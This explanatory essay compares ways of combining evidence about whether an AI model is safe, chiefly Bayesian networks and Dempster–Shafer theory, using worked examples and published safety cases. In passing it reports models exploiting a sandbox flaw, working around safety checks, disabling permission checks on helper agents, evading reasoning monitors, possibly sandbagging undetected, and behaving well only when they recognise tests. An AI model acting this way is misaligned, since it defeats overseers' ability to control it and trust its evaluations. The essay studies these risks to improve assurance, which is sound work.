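# Representing second-order uncertainty when combining evidence about the safety of AI systems

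## What has to be combined, and why one number may not be enough

Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about how well founded a probability is, as distinct from uncertainty about the event itself. A forecaster with decades of local records and a visitor who arrived this morning may both put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, but one look at the sky could change the visitor's estimate and probably would not change the forecaster's.

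The distinction matters to AI developers, who must judge whether a model is safe enough before releasing it. Their evidence comes from sources as different as tests of behaviour, audits by other models, studies of the model's internal workings, and expert opinion. Some of these may contradict others, several may be wrong for the same reason, and together they may leave a great deal unknown. Five formal methods for combining such evidence differ mainly in how they express the firmness of the result. Bayesian networks give a single probability, calculated from a diagram of how the sources depend on one another. Dempster–Shafer theory leaves part of the belief uncommitted. Subjective logic adds an explicit measure of uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Imprecise probabilities replace the single number with a range. Baconian confidence grades a claim by how many of the specific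 reasons for doubting it investigators have removed.

### The evidence behind a release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each Claude model it releases, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how much material goes into one judgement about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and conduct are those its developers intend. The assessors ran fixed behavioural tests and automated interactive audits. They also examined the model's internal activity, measured its ability to evade oversight, reviewed training data, monitored pilot use inside the company and considered reports from outside testers. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and the targeted evaluations generated tens of thousands.

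The results come in different units. The automated audit produced a ranking, in which Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than two other Claude models. Monitoring of internal use produced a frequency, with the model working around a safety check or launching helper agents with permission checks off in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a covert side task without detection, gave success rates of 22 per cent with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. One outside partner also observed an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity, in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment that should contain it, and read files outside.

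These findings can't be converted to a common scale. LinuxArena measures what the model can do, whereas the monitoring frequency measures what it tends to do, counting only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic took the model's skill at covert tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor, so the LinuxArena result also affects how much to trust the monitoring frequency.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for AI safety into seven families, which they expect to overlap: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. They explain that a safety case is harder to make for AI than for a railway signal or a reactor because engineers build those to a specification and can check them against it, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after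 training. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so assessors compare the system with an earlier one that was never certified.

### From separate findings to a verdict

Older industries move from evidence to judgement with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Lee and colleagues describe a common layout made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, e.g. that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is an artefact such as test results. The argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence, and any combining of evidence has to happen in the argument.

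Feakins and colleagues find that step missing in places. In one published framework for AI safety cases, evidence is attached directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. They also object more broadly that people working on AI safety cases tend to call a model safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base the safety case for an engine mainly on decisions they made throughout its development. If Feakins and colleagues are right, much of the evidence for AI safety is the absence of problems during testing.

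Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured like a safety case. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, most of them graded in words. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment is pervasive if it would show across a broad range of inputs, and severe if it could contribute to one of the paths to catastrophe that Anthropic lists. Four sub-claims support the grade: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with adversarially designed training, "somewhat unlikely" given the actual training process, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment.

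The conclusion is thus stronger than any one of the reasons for it. Four partial reasons may add up to a good one, but only to the extent that they do not all fail together. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's concession that if Claim 1 were false, and the models did have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims would fail too.

On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. The August report, which covers Mythos 5, the same underlying model, rated the risk as low. Anthropic would have kept the rating at "very low" on the strength of its claims, but it chose "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. In the September system card, it added that its arguments probably still supported a lower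 rating. Anthropic does not use the two labels loosely. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary said "low" where the body said "very low". The rating of an existing model therefore rose because Anthropic trusted its arguments less, even though they still supported the same conclusion as before.

A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell any of this. The same word would fit a model that firm evidence had shown to pose a small but real danger. Mowshowitz points out that the total could also be "low" because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which alone keeps the total from being any lower.

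Anthropic treated the risk from the automation of AI research differently. According to the September card, it kept the risk level at low and stated separately, also in words, that it was less confident than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests had saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale, and there were early signs of acceleration. The card also contains a judgement purely about the amount of evidence. Staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the August report, so Anthropic gave the alignment assessment "somewhat" less weight. It left its confidence in the broader claims essentially unchanged, because several converging sub-claims support each of them.

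When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported both favourable and unfavourable safety findings in the system card. Models of this class could evade monitors of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, though mostly in tests where the assessors had told the model to do so. But Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The passage gives no weight to either finding. OpenAI also admitted in the card, as the publication Transformer pointed out, that it would probably not catch the model if it tried covertly to sandbag, i.e. to underperform on purpose. This admission lowers the value of other findings without being evidence that the model does anything wrong, and it has no obvious place in a plain list of results.

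An earlier document, Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on its Opus 4 model, was more explicit about which evidence bears on which danger. Anthropic went through possible paths to catastrophe one at a time and stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its goals and values, the company's ability to detect and respond, and factors specific to that path. It found strong reassurance against harms that would need long, reliable and undetected effort, and less against one-off actions.

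Anthropic repeated the "low" rating on 22 September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating for the next Mythos model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he objected to the procedure. As he sees it, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, though he grants that this mostly leads to good decisions. For biological risk, he asks the company to state which higher number would have changed the answer. A developer can do that only if it has some rule for getting from the numbers to the answer.

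### Probability, likelihood and independence

Probability here means degree of confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone with given evidence should expect a claim to be true. It need not be a frequency. For example, the claim that a particular model works covertly against its developers can have a probability even though it is either true or false and there is no population of repeated cases to count. The prior is the probability of a claim before the evidence in question is considered.

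The likelihood ratio measures the force of that evidence. It is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a claim S, its denial not-S and a result E, Bayes' rule reads:

P(S given E) / P(not-S given E) = [P(E given S) / P(E given not-S)] × [P(S) / P(not-S)]

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that a model is safe by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes it a fifth of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the prior probability of safety is 0.5, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a pass raises them to 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83. If the prior probability is 0.1, the same pass raises it to only 0.36.

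How two results combine depends on whether they are independent, which here means that someone who already knew whether S was true would learn nothing about one result from seeing the other. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose there is a second test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time, a ratio of 3.33. If the tests are independent, two passes together have a ratio of about 16.7, and the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.94. But if every unsafe model that passes the first test also passes the second, the second pass adds no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at 0.83.

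Probabilities also mix randomness (aleatory uncertainty) with ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so might someone who knows only that the coin may be bent in an unknown direction. A thousand tosses would remove most of the second person's ignorance but wouldn't make the next toss of a fair coin more predictable. A model's test results involve both kinds of uncertainty, because its outputs vary from run to run. Whether the model is secretly working against its developers is a fixed fact, so uncertainty about that is entirely epistemic.

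### Two estimates of 0.9

Suppose that one system has succeeded in 9 trials out of 10 and another in 900 out of 1,000. Both have an observed success rate of 0.9, and someone who had to bet on the next trial might reasonably offer the same odds on either. If each system then fails ten times in a row, the first rate halves to 0.45 (9 out of 20), while the second falls only to 0.89 (900 out of 1,010).

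The two estimates already differed in their uncertainty before the failures occurred. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1 after the ten trials, and from 0.88 to 0.92 after the thousand. Reporting only "0.9" omits this difference. It matters most to a developer who can still choose to wait, because another week of testing might change the first estimate substantially but would probably not change the second much.

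Ordinary probability can handle this much. A Bayesian can use a distribution over the unknown success rate, wide after ten trials and narrow after a thousand, and report its spread along with its average. A one-off claim about a single model is harder, because there is no success rate to be uncertain about. The five methods differ largely over what should replace the trial count when there are no trials.

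The arithmetic also assumes that all the trials are alike. If a system succeeded nine times in ten, the chance of ten straight failures would be one in ten billion. An engineer who saw them after 900 successes in 1,000 trials would reasonably suspect that something had changed, or that the earlier trials had never tested the right thing, rather than just lower the estimated rate to 0.89. Anthropic faced a milder case of this in the summer, when outside evaluators caught a few incidents that its internal evaluations had missed. Those incidents counted for more than their number because they cast doubt on what the clean results had been measuring.

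### An example for all five methods

A small example with invented figures lets us compare the methods on the same evidence. The claim S is that the deployed model does not covertly work against its developers. Behavioural tests (A) and an audit by another model (B) find no problems. A probe (C), a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, raises an alarm.

| Source | Direction | Weight | Uncommitted | Likelihood if S | Likelihood if not-S |
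|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: behavioural tests, clean | for S | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B: audit by another model, clean | for S | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C: internal probe, alarm | against S | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 |

The prior for S is 0.5. The uncommitted part of a weight supports neither S nor its denial. For example, the 0.20 beside A is the uncommitted part of A's weight, so it is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

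Dempster–Shafer theory can take the weights more or less as they stand, but a Bayesian calculation needs likelihoods, and the step from one to the other is open to dispute. The likelihoods in the table follow from one particular reading. Let 0.80 be the chance that the behavioural tests work as intended, and assume that tests which do not work come back clean whatever the model is like. A safe model then passes for certain, and an unsafe one passes only when the tests are broken, i.e. with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 5. Someone who thinks that broken tests give clean and dirty results at random would arrive at 0.9 against 0.1, a ratio of 9. Someone else might take 0.80 to be simply the probability of S after seeing A, which from an even prior implies a ratio of 4. On A alone, the three readings put S at 0.83, 0.90 and 0.80. When two methods disagree about the example, part of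 the gap may therefore come from the translation, before either method has combined anything. (Whether experts can supply trustworthy weights in the first place is a separate problem.)

The example tests each method in three ways. One test is how the method handles conflict, which occurs when some evidence supports a claim and other evidence supports its denial. Here, A and B favour S and C opposes it. A developer would want to know whether a moderate final figure comes from mildly favourable evidence or from strong evidence on both sides.

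Another is how the method handles a common cause, a single factor that can make several sources wrong together. A and B both observe behaviour, so a model that recognised when it was being tested could behave well for both. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz argues that awareness would undermine the tests most in a dangerously misaligned model, which is the kind of model they are meant to detect. The probe might avoid this problem because it reads internal activity, but that is uncertain.

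The remaining test is whether each method's output distinguishes ignorance, the lack of evidence either way, from evenly balanced evidence. An assessor who has examined nothing and an assessor with ten equally good findings, five for S and five against, could both write down 0.5.

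## Bayesian networks, which model how sources depend on one another

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the things an assessor is uncertain about, with tables of probabilities used for calculation. An assessor who used one would also give 0.5 in both of the earlier cases, but one network would contain no findings, while the other would contain ten and show how far each had changed the overall probability.

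Each node stands for an uncertain question, such as whether the model is safe or whether the audit found any problems. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node when the child's probability depends directly on the parent. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a prior. In the simplest network for the common example, arrows run from S to A, B and C. The table for A has two rows, one for a safe model, which passes the behavioural tests with probability 1, and one for an unsafe model, which passes with probability 0.2.

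An assessor also makes an assumption by leaving out an arrow. If A and B share no parent except S, and no arrow joins them, the network treats them as independent once S is known. Such assumptions keep the work manageable, since this network needs seven separate numbers, while a full table of probabilities for S and the three results would need 15.

To update the network, the assessor sets each observed node to its observed value, and software applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Information flows against the arrows as well as along them, so a clean audit raises the probability of S and of any other cause that would make an audit clean. If the assessor then confirms one of those other causes, S loses much of the support the audit gave it.

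### The common example, with and without a shared cause

In the simplest network, the likelihood ratios multiply. The ratios are 5 for the clean tests, 3.33 for the clean audit and 0.4 for the alarm, and their product is 6.67. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of S is 0.87.

The multiplication is legitimate only if A and B have nothing in common apart from S, and both of them observe behaviour. So let us add a node for test recognition. With probability 0.15, an unsafe model recognises tests and passes them all. The separate pass rates for unsafe models stay at 0.2 and 0.3, which means that an unsafe model without this ability must pass less often than before: 5.9 per cent of the time for the behavioural tests and 17.6 per cent for the audit. The chance that an unsafe model passes both is then

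0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 × 0.176 = 0.159

It was 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 under independence. The combined likelihood ratio of the two clean results falls from 16.7 to 6.3, and S falls to 0.72.

| Probability of S | A and B clean, no alarm | A and B clean, alarm from C | Any number of further clean tests, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent given S and given not-S | 0.94 | 0.87 | approaches 1 |
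| With test recognition | 0.86 | 0.72 | at most 0.87 |

The last column matters most to a developer planning more tests. A model that recognises every test will pass any number of them, so the likelihood ratio for clean results cannot exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Without the alarm, S therefore cannot exceed 0.87. (The match with the 0.87 for independent sources is a coincidence of the invented figures.) A and B alone already bring S to 0.86, so more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing.

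Real test suites overlap in this way. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The case drew on eleven tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the eleven depended on the model noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file. They estimated that there were about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent tests would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.99, while three would raise it to 0.77.

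A network corrects only for the common causes its builder includes. An assessor who had never thought of test recognition would have got 0.87 from the software and no warning. Checking A and B separately would not have revealed the problem, since their individual pass rates are the same in both networks. The assessor would have had to measure how often the two sources err together.

### Whether doubt about a probability needs a calculus of its own

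Defenders of Bayesian networks argue that second-order uncertainty needs no new mathematics, because doubt about a source or a parameter can be treated as another variable that follows the same rules as the rest. An assessor who doubts that the safety tests work can add a node for whether they work, and one who is unsure whether unsafe models pass 10 or 30 per cent of the time can add a node with those two values.

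The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these networks, gave the fullest version of the argument. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) proposes that when people say they are unsure of a probability, they mean they can think of fairly likely contingencies that would change their estimate a good deal. Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one minted in a crooked gambler's basement, which has an 80 per cent chance of being fair and a 10 per cent chance of being loaded each way, so that heads comes up 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Both coins have a 0.5 probability of heads, but the gambler's coin also has a spread of possible values, from 0.4 to 0.6, which anyone can read off the model that produced the 0.5. New evidence can widen the spread without moving the average. For example, proof that the gambler had tampered with the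 coin would rule out the fair coin but leave the probability of heads at 0.5.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg went further and argued that second-order probabilities make no difference to a decision. (Both papers date from the late 1980s and went online much later.) Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, considers someone who is unsure which of several probability distributions is correct. Let Q(i) be the probability that distribution Pᵢ is the correct one, and let U(a, w) be the value of taking action a if the world turns out to be w. The expected value of the action is

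Σᵢ Q(i) Σ_w Pᵢ(w) U(a, w) = Σ_w [Σᵢ Q(i) Pᵢ(w)] U(a, w)

The two sides differ only in the order of the sums. The bracket on the right is the average probability of w, a single number that doesn't include the spread around it. Someone who must bet once, now, on the gambler's coin should therefore bet as if it were fair. Kyburg concluded that one joint distribution over the possible worlds and the possible distributions can be used for everything that second-order probabilities were meant for.

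The standard reply is that people seldom have to make a single bet with no chance to learn first. Kyburg himself reports the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that second-order probabilities govern how a person's first-order probabilities change with new evidence. In another of Pearl's coin examples, a faulty machine produces 49 per cent double-headed coins, 49 per cent double-tailed coins and 2 per cent fair ones. The first toss of a coin from this machine has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but after one head the chance of another is 0.99. Seeing one toss before betting would therefore be worth almost the whole stake, while with an ordinary coin it would be worth nothing.

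Pieces of evidence also depend on one another when they share an uncertain parameter. Suppose the pass rate for unsafe models is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent. A single pass is then as strong as evidence as it would be if the rate were known to be 20 per cent. But an unsafe model would pass two such tests 5 per cent of the time, rather than the 4 per cent expected with a known rate, because the unknown rate is a common cause of both results and a first pass makes the higher rate more likely.

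The same analysis splits the 0.72 in the common example into two cases. It treats test recognition as an ability that the model has or lacks whatever its aims, and that affects the results only if the model is unsafe. Given all three findings, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 0.15 to 0.38. S stands at 0.29 if the model has the ability, because the clean results are then worthless and only the alarm counts, and at 0.97 if it doesn't. A developer who had to decide today could simply use 0.72. A developer who would release only above 0.95, say, should first find out whether the model can recognise tests, since there is a 62 per cent chance that it can't, which would put S above the threshold.

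Kyburg and Pearl are therefore right that ordinary probability can represent this kind of doubt, but a developer who publishes only the final number leaves it out. Some engineers do use it. *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases* (Gattani, 2023) uses a network to calculate the fewest experiments needed to bring a safety claim to a chosen level of confidence.

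Pearl's measure of firmness depends on which contingencies the modeller writes down, a weakness he acknowledges. He relays a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same probability. To prevent this, Pearl allows only the direct causes of the event and of the observations, but a modeller can still overlook one of those causes. In the simplest network for the common example, nothing except S influences the results, so by Pearl's rule the 0.87 has no spread. Leaving test recognition out of the network makes the model look safer and the estimate look firmer.

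### A network for software testing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a Bayesian network to assess how likely a piece of software is to be correct, given that it has passed its tests. The specification, which sets out what the software should do, is a parent of both the software and the test oracle, which decides whether a test output is right. The software and the oracle are the parents of the test result. One mistake in the specification can therefore produce both faulty software and an oracle that approves it.

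They assume that the specification is 99 per cent likely to be correct, and that the software is 99 per cent likely to be correct if the specification is, and 50 per cent likely otherwise. After a passed test, the network gives 99.49 per cent confidence in the software, even though incorrect software would pass 33.07 per cent of the time. Confidence is this high because the assumptions made the software 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before the test. The pass multiplied the odds of correctness by only about three. Someone who saw only the 99.49 per cent figure might easily think it came mainly from the testing.

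Bloomfield and Rushby trace the weakness partly to the oracle, which is hard to check directly. They therefore add a node for the testability of the specification, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to expose its errors. If the developers test only when testability is high, incorrect software passes 13.33 per cent of the time and confidence after a pass rises to 99.85 per cent. A failed test also becomes more informative, because the chance that the software is correct despite failing drops from 59 to 36 per cent.

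The published tables contain an error. They give incorrect software a 5 per cent chance of passing under a correct oracle and a 30 per cent chance under a bad one, so its overall pass rate cannot be the reported 33 per cent. Changing the 30 to about 86 reproduces every result that Bloomfield and Rushby report. With 30, incorrect software would pass about 14 per cent of the time, and confidence after a pass would be 99.79 per cent. Using 86 instead of 30 more than doubles the pass rate of incorrect software but changes confidence after a pass by only three tenths of a percentage point, too little for a reader who sees only the confidence figure to notice the error.

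Bloomfield and Rushby say their inputs were "plucked from the air". They argue that filling in the probability tables is still useful because it forces people to think about how the parts of an argument depend on one another, and that these relationships matter more than the values. Bloomfield also helped review Google DeepMind's safety case, where the reviewers chose not to publish likelihoods because they considered the numbers too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. Instead, they asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and graded the answer in words. They judged that the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model failed at the tasks set, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The two reviewers who did this work found the process valuable but its outputs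 "not directly useful". The same seems true of filling in probability tables for AI systems at present.

### When good news lowers confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two arguments, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a network to examine how much the second argument adds to confidence in the claim. In their example, the claim was that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument rested on tests without a failure, and the other on verification, a check that the system conforms to its specification. As in Bloomfield and Rushby's network, whether the oracle was correct depended on whether the specification was. Littlewood and Wright made the cautious assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes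 verification against a wrong specification. They then solved the network algebraically, with twelve free parameters, instead of running it on one set of numbers.

In one plausible case, either leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together left 0.045. That is a substantial gain, but simply multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. How much a second leg helps depends heavily on the common cause. In another case, with a 20 per cent chance that the specification was wrong, the remaining doubt was 0.0002 if a wrong specification always came with a correct oracle, and 0.098 if it always came with a wrong one.

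With one set of parameters, 17,921 tests without a failure cut confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. Rushby, in the slides *Hugin Intro*, sums up the paradox as "more test success, less system correctness". A long clean record can come from a very reliable system or from an oracle that misses failures. In this case the record raised the probability of a wrong oracle from under 1 per cent to 47 per cent, which made a wrong specification, and therefore a bad system, more probable.

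With other parameters, each leg raised confidence when used alone, but an engineer who already had the test results would have become less confident on learning that the system had also passed verification. Confidence rose from 0.800 to 0.9996 with testing alone, to 0.966 with verification alone, and to 0.967 with both.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these parameters seem unlikely to match real experts' beliefs, since they include near-certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether the paradox arises in practice. They also prove that if the claim is that the system never fails, a clean test record can't lower confidence in it. The paradox can arise only if the claim permits occasional failures, so that a clean record is surprising even when the claim is true.

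The common example is immune for the same reason, because a safe model always passes. Suppose instead that a safe model makes an innocent slip on 1 per cent of tests, while an unsafe model that recognises tests makes none. A safe model would then get through 500 tests without a slip less than 1 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one at least 15 per cent of the time. From a prior of 0.5, 500 clean tests would lower S to about 0.04. We don't know whether real models behave like this, but before treating a perfect score as good news, an assessor should ask how many slips a safe model would make.

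Littlewood and Wright concluded that networks should be treated with "great respect and humility". They doubted that anyone would have noticed or understood these effects by entering numbers into a software package and reading off the answer.

### Copied networks and sensitivity analysis

Drawing a network by hand is slow, and a safety case already contains a diagram of claims and evidence. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2011) proposed basing the network on the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the resulting network merely repeats the argument's layout, with an arrow from each claim to the one it supports. A safety argument does not normally show that two pieces of evidence could fail for the same reason, so a network copied from it adds complexity without the main benefit of modelling such dependencies.

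Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, criticised the same proposal for a different reason, its lack of explicit rules for turning an argument into a network, and supplied rules of their own. When two items support a claim separately, their rule combines the weights of A and B in the common example, 0.8 and 0.7, into 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, whether or not the model could recognise tests. Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, derived their network from formal definitions and report sensible values in scenarios where earlier methods had produced unrealistic ones. Bloomfield and Rushby still have the better case on this point, because better rules can correct the arithmetic but can't add a dependence that nobody wrote into the argument.

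To guard against guesswork in the tables, assessors usually run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see how the result changes. Guiochet and colleagues recommend a tornado graph, which varies one input at a time across its plausible range and shows how far each moves the conclusion. In the common example with test recognition, S rises from 0.56 to 0.79 as the probe's false-alarm rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because an alarm is weaker evidence if safe models often set it off. S falls from 0.87 to 0.67 as the probability of test recognition rises from zero to 0.2, the highest value that the pass rates allow. It falls only from 0.73 to 0.69 as the behavioural tests' pass rate for unsafe models rises from 0.15 to 0.30. The developer should therefore study the probe's false alarms and the model's ability to recognise tests before refining the tests themselves. This advice holds even though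 every number is invented, provided that the ranges are reasonable.

Sensitivity analysis is much less useful when the network is missing a node. In the network without test recognition, doubling or halving the behavioural tests' pass rate for unsafe models varies S from 0.77 to 0.93. Adding test recognition lowers S to 0.72, which is outside that range, even though the pass rate stays the same.

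The assessor must also choose how wide to make the ranges, which is another judgement about probabilities. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises this objection to higher-order probabilities in general. If the probability of an event is uncertain, it is odd to be certain about the probability of that probability, and a small error at either level can change a decision. An assessor with no idea how often unsafe models recognise tests must still enter a figure, or a distribution over figures, to get an answer from a standard Bayesian network.

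## Dempster–Shafer theory, which leaves some belief uncommitted

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor who has no figure to enter leave belief uncommitted. They distribute a total weight of 1 over the possible answers, but can put some of it on a group of answers without dividing it among them. Each claim then has two numbers instead of one. Belief is the weight of evidence that supports the claim, and plausibility is the weight that does not contradict it.

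*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three unseen sides. The same person might give a probability of 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number would not show that half the sides are unseen.

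### Masses, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a frame, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. For a roll of the die the frame is {star, blank}, and for the common example it is {S, not-S}. A mass function m gives every subset of the frame a weight of zero or more. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set, which stands for a contradiction, gets none. The mass on a set is the part of the evidence that points to that set without favouring anything smaller inside it. For any claim X,

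Bel(X) = Σ m(Y), summed over every non-empty set Y that lies inside X

Pl(X) = Σ m(Y), summed over every set Y that overlaps X, which equals 1 − Bel(not-X)

The masses for the die are 1/6 on {star}, 2/6 on {blank} and 3/6 on {star, blank}. Only the first set lies inside {star}, so the belief in star is 1/6. The first and third sets overlap {star}, so its plausibility is 4/6. If all the mass is on single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

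When there are more than two possibilities, an undivided mass can cover just some of them. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, imagines a witness with a reliability of 0.7 who testifies that a murderer is male. The only male suspects are Phil and Tom, so a mass of 0.7 goes on the set {Phil, Tom}, and the testimony gives no reason to split it between them. If the investigators then learn that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom.

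### From Dempster's mapping to Shafer's witness

The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967 in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. He started with known probabilities on one set of possibilities and linked each member of that set to several members of another. This gave a lower and an upper probability for each claim about the second set. The paper also gave a rule for combining sources.

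Dempster was working on statistical inference, but Glenn Shafer, who took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971, wanted to use the same rules for evidence of any kind. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that the laws of probability seemed convincing for frequencies but not for degrees of belief. Shafer's 1973 doctoral dissertation renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and the theory became widely known through Shafer's 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

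Shafer illustrates the theory with a witness who may be unreliable. Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like Betty are reliable 90 per cent of the time. If Betty is reliable, the tree fell. If she is unreliable, her report is no evidence either way, so the tree may or may not have fallen. The mapping therefore sends "reliable" to {fell} and "unreliable" to {fell, did not fall}. His belief that the tree fell is 0.9, his belief that it did not is 0, and the remaining 0.1 is uncommitted. He can assign these values without estimating how often trees fall on cars.

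The weights in the common example work in the same way, with the behavioural tests as a witness who is 80 per cent reliable.

### Dempster's rule, step by step

We combine two sources by listing every way in which each could be working or not, multiplying the weights, and checking what each combination implies. For the clean tests (A) and the clean audit (B), the weight is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 that both work, 0.24 that only the tests work, 0.14 that only the audit works, and 0.06 that neither works. In every case but the last, at least one working source supports S, so belief in S is 0.94. Nothing supports not-S, so the plausibility of S is 1.

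When witnesses agree, their uncommitted parts multiply, a principle Shafer credits to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. Here the product is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Shafer also defined the weight of evidence from a source with support p as −log(1 − p), so that weights from agreeing sources add. Using natural logarithms, the tests have a weight of 1.61 and the audit 1.20.

The alarm from the probe (C) puts 0.60 on not-S and leaves 0.40 uncommitted. Combining it with the other two gives four cases.

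| | Probe works, so not-S (0.60) | Probe does not work (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or audit work, so S (0.94) | 0.564, contradiction | 0.376, supports S |
| Neither works (0.06) | 0.036, supports not-S | 0.024, uncommitted |

More than half the weight falls on a combination that cannot occur, since the model would have to be both safe and unsafe. Dempster's rule discards that weight and divides the rest by what remains, 1 − 0.564 = 0.436. Belief in S becomes 0.376/0.436 = 0.86, and belief in not-S becomes 0.08. The remaining 0.055 is uncommitted, so the plausibility of S is 0.92. In general,

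m(Z) = [Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y), over all X and Y whose overlap is Z] / (1 − K)

where K is the total weight of the pairs that have no overlap.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer justifies the division as ordinary Bayesian conditioning. Before the sources report, each may or may not be working. Once they contradict each other, the assessor can rule out the possibility that they are all working. Smets prefers to leave the 0.564 on the empty set as a measure of conflict. Others have proposed different rules, partly because of an example by Lotfi Zadeh in which rescaling gives a strange result.

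The multiplication also assumes that the sources fail independently, which A and B do not if the model can recognise both. (A "cautious" rule exists for sources whose evidence may overlap.)

### Agreement with the Bayesian calculation

Before rescaling, the plausibility of S is 0.376 + 0.024 = 0.4, and that of not-S is 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. Their ratio is 6.67, the same likelihood ratio that produces the simplest Bayesian network's 0.87. Rescaling divides both plausibilities by 0.436, so their ratio does not change.

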